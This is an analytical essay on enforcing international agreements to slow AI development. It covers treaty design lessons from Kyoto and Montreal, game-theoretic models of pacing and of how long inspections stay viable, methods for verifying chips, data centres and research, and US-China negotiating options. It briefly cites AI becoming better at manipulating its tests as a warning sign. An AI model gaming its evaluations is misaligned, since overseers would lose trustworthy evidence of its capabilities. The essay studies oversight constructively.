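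A fine avoids this problem because the others can go on cooperating while the cheat pays. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q* in each period and it then pays a fine *F*, complying pays when

*q* × *F* ≥ 0.045.

The fine has to be at least 0.09 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and at least 0.45 if they catch one in ten. The larger fine is more than seven times what a member earns from the agreement in a period.

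A state can also leave the agreement instead of paying a fine. If the penalty for being outside is exactly 0.030 per period, a state does equally well by staying or leaving, so even a small fine would make it leave. With a δ of 0.9, a state would stay and pay a single fine of 0.09 only if the penalty for being outside were at least 0.039 per period. The penalty for being outside therefore limits how severely an agreement can punish cheating.

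### Kyoto and Montreal

Two environmental treaties show how these incentives work. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average in 2008–2012. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty must persuade countries to join, make them comply, and do both while demanding large changes. He finds that Montreal did all three and Kyoto did none.

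Kyoto had an entry threshold but no penalty for staying out. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan insisted on more generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land before they would ratify. The remaining countries preferred a weaker agreement to none, so the two got their concessions and stayed in, but the treaty was weakened. This kind of renegotiation undermines a threshold. Developing countries joined because the treaty did not require them to cut emissions, and Russia joined with permission to emit far more than it did.

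Canada also shows how little the treaty did to make countries comply. Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 30% above that target. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country also had to agree to its next limit, so it could demand one generous enough to cancel out the penalty. The parties also never made the rule legally binding.

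Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute in which the injured side could impose the punishment itself. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled them illegal. The European Union prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive products such as Florida's citrus fruit. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The United States never considered leaving the organisation, because membership was worth too much.

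The Montreal Protocol bans members from trading the controlled chemicals, and products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. As of 2008, members had never had to use the ban. The threat was credible because carrying it out would also have helped members by stopping production from moving to non-members. Rich countries also pay developing countries' costs of complying, through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Unlike the payments in the seven-country example, this money goes only to developing countries for specific costs, so a rich member cannot claim a share by threatening to leave.

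The treaty now has 198 parties. They have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. Many of these chemicals also warm the planet, and by 2008 the Montreal Protocol had cut greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol had aimed to, according to a study that Barrett cites.

The ozone problem was easier to solve, so the comparison is an imperfect test of treaty design. Ozone loss harmed every country, and replacing the chemicals cost little compared with the skin cancers it prevented. The companies that made the old chemicals were also well placed to sell the new ones. Few owners of AI capital have a substitute product that would make restraint profitable.

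The trade ban was originally meant to cover both goods containing the chemicals and goods made using them, but experts found it impracticable to cover the second group. Chips resemble the first group, since customs officers can stop them at a border. A loan that a bank approves with the help of AI resembles the second. A Montreal-style ban would therefore suit an agreement on computing power better than one on replacing workers.

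In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that warm the planet but do not harm the ozone layer. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs fell in 2024.

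Paying for compliance has become harder. In July 2026 the Ozone Secretariat relayed an expert estimate that developing countries would need $1.2–1.7 billion from the fund for 2027–2029. In November the parties agreed on $695 million, only $360 million of it new. The previous three-year package was nearly $1 billion, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *MOP35*. The new total covers only 41–58% of the estimate, though the Secretariat calls it adequate. If the shortfall lasts, some countries will have less reason to comply.

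Members also sometimes seem unable to see what others are doing. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, one of the most potent of these gases, still don't match the emissions countries report. At their November meeting, the parties encouraged one another to share data voluntarily but could not agree on how to run additional monitoring stations.

### When two developers can pace each other

If there are only two AI developers, they may hold back without a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximising developers would slow down voluntarily. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while safety research can handle the most capable model. Once it can't, a disaster can strike at any moment and would end both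 firms' profits.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *b*. A single hazard rate, *h*, represents the risk of racing. If both firms slow from racing to speed *g*, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). If only one slows, it gives up more, (1 − *g*)*a*, because its rival's progress still lowers its profits at the full rate *b*. Comparing these losses with the hazard gives three cases.

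| Hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| *h* below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not |
| *h* between the two values | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| *h* above (1 − *g*)*a* | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

In one of the paper's examples, *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *g*, the speed of safety research, is 0.5. Pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.5, and racing stops being an equilibrium above 1. If *g* were 0.9, these thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because firms give up less by waiting for it. More patient firms are also more likely to pace themselves, unless the hazard stays the same however far the firms get ahead of safety research.

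The middle case resembles an assurance game. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. In the paper's example, a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.345 if it races from the start. The loss is small enough that a real company might try slowing down first, particularly if doing so could change its rival's mind.

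Cooperation here can work without a threat to race forever. In one version of pacing, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader waits if safety research is close enough behind. If the research is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

The model leaves out harm to anyone but the two firms. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about harm to others would pace themselves more readily. But the model also assumes that the firms know how far safety research has progressed and cannot speed it up. If two developers disagreed about where the danger begins, each could think it was pacing itself while the other considered it to be racing.

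Pacing also becomes harder if firms can hide their progress. Suppose each developer releases a new model after a fixed delay, and rivals cannot see it until then. A firm that starts racing in secret builds up a lead during the delay and keeps it even if its rival then races too. For the values above, with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3, the paper's formula implies that firms can still pace themselves if the delay is at most 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, or 0.61 units at a hazard of 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but raising the hazard by half makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long. Once the hazard reaches 1, firms can pace themselves however long the delay.

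Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a developer can gain by letting embedded evaluators report on its internal models. Ding finds that news of a developer's progress can make its rival speed up. The findings differ because Ding's rival doesn't know whether it is behind, while Fudenberg and Koh's two firms start level and each wants proof that the other hasn't pulled ahead.

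## What inspectors would have to see

The threat of a fine, or of an end to cooperation, deters only breaches that other members can find in time. In the seven-country example, governments complied if the others would notice cheating soon enough. The deadline is stricter for a pause in AI development, because a country that cheats for long enough may gain a lead the others cannot undo. Whether inspectors can meet that deadline depends on what the agreement limits, since a data centre is much easier to see than an experiment or a decision not to hire.

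### How long inspectors would have

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and this learning accounts for 81% of its progress at first.

If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer, so catching up takes longer than six months. In a simplified version with constant research speed, it takes

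ln(1 + *u*)/*f* months.

Here *f* is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and *u* is the initial ratio of its progress from that learning to its progress from its own research. If *f* is 13.2% and *u* is 3.9, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

The pause freezes both countries' AI but not their chip stocks. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret project that starts later in the pause therefore has more chips and catches up sooner.

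The game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country breaks the pause and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If inspectors find the breach in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1. Cheating is therefore no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%.

Suppose inspectors would find a continuing breach at an average rate of *m* times a month. Their chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*), so deterrence requires

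*m* × *w* ≥ 0.383.

As *w* shrinks, *m* has to rise. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and a country gains only 1.5 from cooperating, so it will not pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Time a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
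| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost of inspections passes 1.5 after 18.9 months. Both governments would then rather race than pay it, even though the gap between their AI systems has not changed.

The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating rival caught up. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation never begins. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, or if the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation ends at month 10.9. It lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also commit to equal safety research and inspectors can check it, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

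A follower catches up faster when it has as much computing power as the leader. If it is still six months behind and relies only on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by the paper's formula it would last only about five months.

Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it sounds. If a government cheated at the start despite a 32% chance of being caught in time, it would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take monitoring that costs each country 5.2, more than three times what the country gains from the agreement.

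In Gan's simulation, a race at full speed ends in catastrophe with 80% probability, compared with 27% after a 12-month mutual pause and 7% after a 24-month one. These results assume that the first country to finish developing the most advanced AI also ends the danger from the other country. If it doesn't, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

Gan offers the dates as illustrations rather than forecasts, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The game covers a single decision at a review date, with no renegotiation or renewal, although repeated renewals could make an agreement easier to sustain. It also leaves out false alarms by inspectors, which could make an agreement harder to sustain. Finally, it assumes that the leader's own chance to cheat is fixed. If that chance grows with computing power too, cooperation can end at month 12.4.

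The game also assumes that being overtaken is a strategic defeat. But in the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader and still finishes second, because the leader restarts after 36 months with far more computing power. Cheating then benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

The game also assumes a 40% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, compared with 80% in the simulation. At 80%, a leader that detected cheating would do better to keep waiting than to race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, but if the risk starts at 80%, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

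The model is most useful for identifying what shortens the time inspectors have. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause called Plan A. If computing power kept growing during the pause, inspectors would have less and less time. An agreement that also limited chips would slow this loss of time, and chips are among the easier things to check.

### What each limit leaves visible

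The times below are rough and assume that members give inspectors full access.

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors could observe | Who could observe it | How soon | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Production and sales records, large buildings, electricity use | Chip makers, customs officers, intelligence agencies | New chips at the factory; large sites during construction | Older chips with unknown owners; small sites |
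| Large training runs | Activity in registered data centres | Resident inspectors, monitoring devices | During the run | Runs at unregistered sites |
| AI-led research | Code, experiment logs, what models work on | Embedded evaluators, automated reviewers, whistleblowers | Days to weeks in a registered laboratory | Small experiments and unrecorded ideas |
| Use of AI labour | Payroll, purchases of AI services | Tax authorities | Months | Whether AI or something else replaced a worker |
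| Profits | Accounts and tax returns | Auditors, tax authorities | A year or more | Profits shifted to another country |

Slow checks do less harm in the last two rows because a later fine can take back the extra profit an employer earns each year by automating too much. A country that secretly builds much more capable AI, by contrast, might be able to refuse any fine.

### Why AI labour is harder to check than a data centre

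A large data centre needs land, cooling equipment and a grid connection, so builders, utilities and planning offices all have records of it. But an employer that hands a task to AI may need only a subscription, and the chips that do the work may be in another country and serve thousands of customers at once. Even an inspector with full access to that data centre could not easily tell which calculations replaced a worker and which helped one.

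Payroll records help, but they measure employment rather than automation, so an inspector who saw only payrolls could suspect the wrong firm. Suppose one call centre cuts its staff from 100 to 70 by moving 30 jobs to a contractor, and automates nothing. Another keeps all 100 staff but doubles the number of calls it answers by using AI to handle half of them.

Tax authorities could learn more by combining records. Employers already report wages, often monthly or quarterly, and invoices show what they buy. An authority could reasonably audit a firm whose wage bill falls while its sales hold steady and its spending on AI rises. It could also compare customers' reported spending on AI with suppliers' reported sales. This would still miss some firms that run AI on their own machines.

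To check a limit on automation, other members of an agreement would also have to trust a national tax authority or see confidential records about the country's companies. They could avoid this by agreeing on a policy, such as an automation tax, instead of a limit. Each member could then read the others' tax laws and compare the published revenue with the size of each economy. They would not know how many tasks each firm had automated, but they could easily spot a government that had stopped collecting the tax.

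Profits are simpler to inspect because companies already measure them, and under the global minimum tax other countries have a reason to check the figures. To enforce an agreement to reinvest less, inspectors could also use the capital spending figures that listed companies publish every quarter, well before their tax returns are due, though private companies publish less.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

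New chips are relatively easy to follow because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. As a last resort, members could halt production.

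*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for, all of which could be in place in about a year. The checks were designed for American export controls, which the United States can impose on sellers by itself. Under a treaty, other governments would have to accept the checks too. The records would expose commercially sensitive information about customers and expansion plans, but not how anyone's AI works.

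Chips that companies have already bought are harder to track. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Epoch AI has matched just 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites.

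Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a more thorough search would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If each were comparable to an H100, together they would provide nearly as much computing power as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. They are very unlikely to all be in one place, so the figure is an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site.

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission and without exposing trade secrets. They reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, because sites of that size need distinctive cooling equipment. One image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. That result comes from a single open study. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state could also deliberately make a site harder to find.

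Electricity records can narrow the search if the host country shares them, but they don't identify AI, because factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 megawatts, but probably not every site above 0.1 megawatts.

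### Why a fixed limit on computing weakens

Many proposals limit how many computing operations a developer may use to train a model. Among four that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, and the two loosest set the limit at 10^27.

The difference between the two limits determines which sites inspectors have to find. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach the lower limit in about three days and the higher one in almost eight years. Sites too small for satellites to find would therefore matter a great deal under the lower limit but hardly at all under the higher one.

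Better algorithms gradually turn the second situation into the first. Suppose the number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once needed 10^27 operations needs 3.7 × 10^25, and 10,000 H100s can train it in about three and a half months instead of eight years. A developer that stayed at the original limit could by then build a model that would have needed 27 times as many operations at the start.

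Members would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capabilities steady, and each reduction would cover more sites, including smaller ones. Better chips add to the problem because they fit the same computing power into a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. Tracking new chips and monitoring registered ones hold up better because inspectors already know those chips exist.

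An agreement could also try to slow the improvement in algorithms by restricting research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a restriction but admits that small experiments would be very hard to detect. Developers worked out around half the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

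Ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large models, so developers eventually need to test them on bigger clusters. If those clusters are registered, inspectors can check whether a training run uses methods that were unknown when the restriction began. These checks could keep developers from using new methods on most of the world's computing power, though they would not stop anyone from thinking of them.

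Inspectors can also monitor people. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, and guesses that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. Both figures depend on people still doing most of the work. Once AI systems can do that work, a secret project needs few researchers, and finding its chips becomes more important. But closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer privacy objections than closely monitoring staff.

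### Checking what a registered chip does

Inspectors visiting a data centre can use existing methods to count chips against a register, confirm that a machine is switched off and ask employees about their work. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that similar access to laboratories and data centres would make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide.

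That is too optimistic if inspectors can only look around and ask questions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Visits also show rivals a site's layout, equipment and staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no member has ever done so.

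Switching chips off is easy to verify but expensive, because idle chips can't serve customers. Monitoring devices could let permitted work continue. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering company Amodo, gives examples of what such devices might prove: that a cluster is running finished models rather than training new ones, that a model in use has passed certain tests, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data.

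One method is to repeat some of the work. A device on the network records fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and the owner declares what the cluster did. Inspectors then run a random sample of the declared tasks again and check whether the results match. If 1% of the declarations were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false declaration. Inspectors would need to examine only a small part of the work, but they would have to be sure that the device had recorded all the traffic.

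Inspectors would also have to trust the device. Chinese and American inspectors might not accept a report from a security feature inside a chip made by the other country. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust.

These devices are not ready for a treaty. Amodo is testing its system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has equipped racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, and the team will publish its findings even if they are negative. Those findings should be better evidence than Amodo's account of its own work, but they may not show how the devices would perform across the thousands of racks in a large data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI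 Governance Initiative, predicts that with a serious effort, countries could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years.

Cryptography could reduce how much secret information inspections expose. An article in Lawfare explains that one party can run agreed code on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct without showing the data. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Nvidia's recent chips already support a related technique, confidential computing, on a limited scale. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that states could not rely on such methods for the most sensitive work without heavy spending on security first.

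### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Evaluators embedded in a laboratory can notice things that no device measures, such as a project that staff refuse to discuss. American companies have started to admit such evaluators, so this method is available now. It also reveals more of a company's research than other methods do, because evaluators have to understand the research to check whether it breaks the rules. A company that accepts an evaluator from its own country might refuse one from a rival state.

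Scher suggests that an AI system could read all of a laboratory's code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would see very little of it. Programmers already use AI to look for errors, but treaty inspectors would also need to know that the system had read all the code, that nobody had tricked it and that it was good enough to recognise forbidden research. A similar system could check what models are working on, but it would give strong assurance only if it covered nearly all the relevant chips, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

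Whistleblowers can reveal sites that no inspector knows about, and they need to disclose only the evidence of a breach. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their reports lead it to collect, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also consider offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Governments could set up a whistleblower program quickly, but they could not predict when a report would arrive, and a project with few human staff would have few potential witnesses.

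For secret projects, Scher rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering as the most promising methods. For registered laboratories, automated checks of code and of what models are doing look better. None of these methods is reliable enough to replace the others.

### What rivals would let each other see

The most revealing inspection methods may be the hardest to agree on. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests left out underground explosions, the one category that required intrusive inspections. If AI negotiations followed the same pattern, a first agreement would cover chips and large data centres but leave out most research. Better algorithms would then weaken the agreement from the start.

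*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for arrangements that both countries might accept. The Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November, with Chinese and Western experts among the authors. The paper examines how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that can be checked. "No training run above 10^26 operations at these sites before July" would be such a claim, while "no dangerous AI" is too broad to check.

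The paper then describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and more research, testing and work with governments and industry will be needed to find practical arrangements acceptable to both countries. It therefore supports preparing for verification but does not claim that a system is ready to install.

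Rivals could do some of that testing together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper, considers verification research well suited to cooperation. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped later arms control talks. A similar experiment for AI could use a few racks of ordinary chips and a publicly available model, so both countries could learn whether the devices worked without revealing anything valuable.

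Official talks have been about something less demanding than inspections. In September 2026, the US and China discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Such a system relies on each country to report its own incidents, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

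## Enforcing an agreement between the United States and China

The United States and China can each veto United Nations Security Council resolutions, so the Council cannot impose sanctions on either of them for breaking an agreement. Breaking the agreement would leave a state worse off only if the other state's response harmed it more than the breach benefited it. Each government would also have to control its own companies, because they do most of the work that an agreement would limit.

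### What the two governments have agreed so far

During Chinese President Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China advanced their talks on AI incidents by agreeing to set up a communication channel for them. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications as well, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical on AI. The statements commit the two countries to exchange views and report incidents, but do not commit them to any limits.

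Xi and President Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Trump told the same gathering that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

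Accounts differ on what the US and Chinese leaders agreed. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) uses the vague phrase "minimum guardrails". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

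The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists chips and export controls among the large disputes that the meeting left unresolved.

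Chinese commentators outside the government have taken the danger seriously while doubting the Americans who warn about it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share offering days before it called for a coordinated pause. DoNews' September column *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳* compares advanced AI to a martial arts manual in a novel by Jin Yong. The master who wins the manual ends the fighting over it by locking it away and forbidding his students to use it. The columnist considers the fear of AI reasonable but says Amodei cannot play the master's part, because he sells AI and his rivals do not accept him as a judge.

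### Amodei's four levels

Amodei's September essay ranks four possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest, according to RFI's Chinese-language report on it (2026). The table's last column adds what would have to deter a breach.

| Level | What both states would accept | How a state could cheat | What would have to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ban on narrow, clearly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Tolerate a careless company, or run a secret weapons programme | Domestic law for companies; the threat of retaliation for a state programme |
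| 2 | Tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release | Keep an untested model for military use | Loss of sales for companies; little for a military |
| 3 | A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Let AI build its successors faster in secret | A matching increase in speed by the other state |
| 4 | A general slowdown or pause | Carry on in secret | Penalties large enough to outweigh a possible lasting military advantage |

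Amodei thinks the first level has a good chance because a biological attack could harm every country. Most breaches would probably come from a company or its customers, and each government has its own reasons to stop them. Those reasons would not necessarily stop a government from running its own weapons programme. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections, and then ran a large secret programme in violation of it.

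The second level would need a global standards body. Amodei considers this feasible but thinks it would be hard to give the body real power, because neither side could easily check whether the other had untested models that it might deploy in secret. If other countries bought only certified models, a company that skipped the tests would lose sales abroad. Refusing to certify a military model would not have this effect, because military models are never put on sale.

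At the third level, AI would still help to build its successors, but more slowly. Amodei argues that each side would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to merely fast, and that this could make AI much safer. He compares this to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the Cold War, which limited missiles but left each superpower able to deter the other. He considers such an agreement difficult but not impossible.

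He supports proposing the fourth level but doubts that it will happen soon, because a state that evaded the inspectors could change the global balance of power. In general, he thinks an agreement must either have extremely reliable verification or be so limited that a betrayal would not threaten the other side's survival. A limited agreement is easier to enforce because a small penalty is enough to deter a breach that gains little.

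In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow and former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs instead of setting a permanent speed limit. Examples include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research or becoming better at manipulating its tests. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards, developers would slow or pause specified work. Governments would give up less today than under a permanent limit, but they could still disagree about whether a sign had appeared.

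### Why equal terms do not suit unequal states

The United States is ahead of China. Trump estimates the lead at about a year, and Amodei says it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. An agreement therefore has to settle what happens to that lead. Suppose one point stands for a month of progress at today's pace, and the United States starts with 12 points and China with none. The table shows how many points each would have after two years under different rules.

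| Rule | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, both keep today's pace | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Both freeze | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Both go at half speed | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Both stop at 18 points | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| United States at quarter speed, China at three-quarter speed | 18 | 18 | 0 |

A freeze keeps China behind for as long as it lasts. A common speed limit does too, and at half speed China would need 24 months instead of 12 to reach the level the United States has today. A common ceiling lets China catch up. If the ceiling were 18 points, the United States would reach it after six months and have to wait there until China reached it a year later. Wagman's warning signs could work like a ceiling, because American developers would probably trigger them first.

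Whether any rule is acceptable to both states depends on what each expects without an agreement. Suppose each government thinks the safety it would gain from an agreement is worth five months of lead. The United States would then accept any agreement that reduces its expected lead by no more than five months, and China would accept any that leaves it at most five months further behind than it otherwise expects to be.

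| American lead the US expects without an agreement | American lead China expects without an agreement | Leads that both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 7 to 17 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 7 to 9 months |
| 18 months | 4 months | None |
| 18 months | 18 months | 13 to 23 months |

In the second row, China might refuse a freeze that leaves it 12 months behind, because if it expects to close most of the gap anyway, it would give up more than it gained. In the third row, both governments want a safer race, but no agreement satisfies both because each is confident of doing well without one. If each thought safety was worth 12 months of lead instead of five, they could agree in all four cases. Evidence about the danger can therefore make an agreement possible even if neither state becomes more trusting.

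Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead in AI so that they can shape its rules, and that their large advantage in computing power makes this possible. That argument gives China little reason to sign an agreement meant to preserve the advantage.

The first SALT agreement, in 1972, set unequal limits on the United States and the Soviet Union. It let the Soviets keep about 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the Americans about 1,050, partly because the Americans were ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. Congress then demanded equal limits in any future treaty. A similar bargain for AI might allow China faster growth in exchange for closer inspections, but an American president would have to defend it at home.

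### Matching a breach

The simplest response to a breach is to do the same. If China exceeded a speed limit, the United States would exceed it too, which would take away the advantage China hoped for. This response needs no court or help from other countries, but it makes AI more dangerous for everyone, including countries that had no part in the dispute.

Enforcement works best when a state can respond to a breach in proportion. Suppose both states are limited to half speed, and China secretly goes at full speed for three months before the United States notices. China has gained 1.5 points. The United States can then go at full speed for three months too, which restores its lead to 12 points, and both states return to the limit. China has gained no advantage, and both states are only 1.5 points further along than the agreement allows.

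At that rate, China would have to cheat unnoticed for two years to catch up. If secret recursive self-improvement let it advance at ten times today's pace, it would catch up in five and a half weeks. A proportionate response would then come too late, so a speed limit would have to cover recursive self-improvement first.

The threat to match a breach is also less credible in a full pause, because carrying it out means ending the pause. In Gan's model, a leader that fears the race enough would rather keep waiting than carry out the threat.

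### Restricting chips and trade

Chip restrictions slow the country they target without speeding up the one that imposes them. American chip makers and foreign data centres also lose some of their customers as a result.

Amodei wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. He would also act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. He believes these measures would greatly widen the American lead over the next three to five years and give democracies more bargaining power.

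But a restriction can enforce an agreement only if the restriction depends on whether China complies. In November Amodei again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they may preserve the American lead, but they don't reward China for keeping a promise or punish it for breaking one. To use chips for enforcement, the United States would have to relax some controls and be ready to restore them.

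Its recent record makes that threat uncertain. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes how both countries escalated their restrictions in 2025 and then negotiated to remove them. By the end of that year, the Trump administration was holding back new controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. In December 2025 the administration also agreed to sell China better chips and got little in return, according to The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025).

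The November 2026 rule is evidence to the contrary, since Washington imposed it just before a summit. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect it to test the truce. The rule shows that the United States will accept some friction over chips, but not that it would accept it to punish a breach of an AI agreement.

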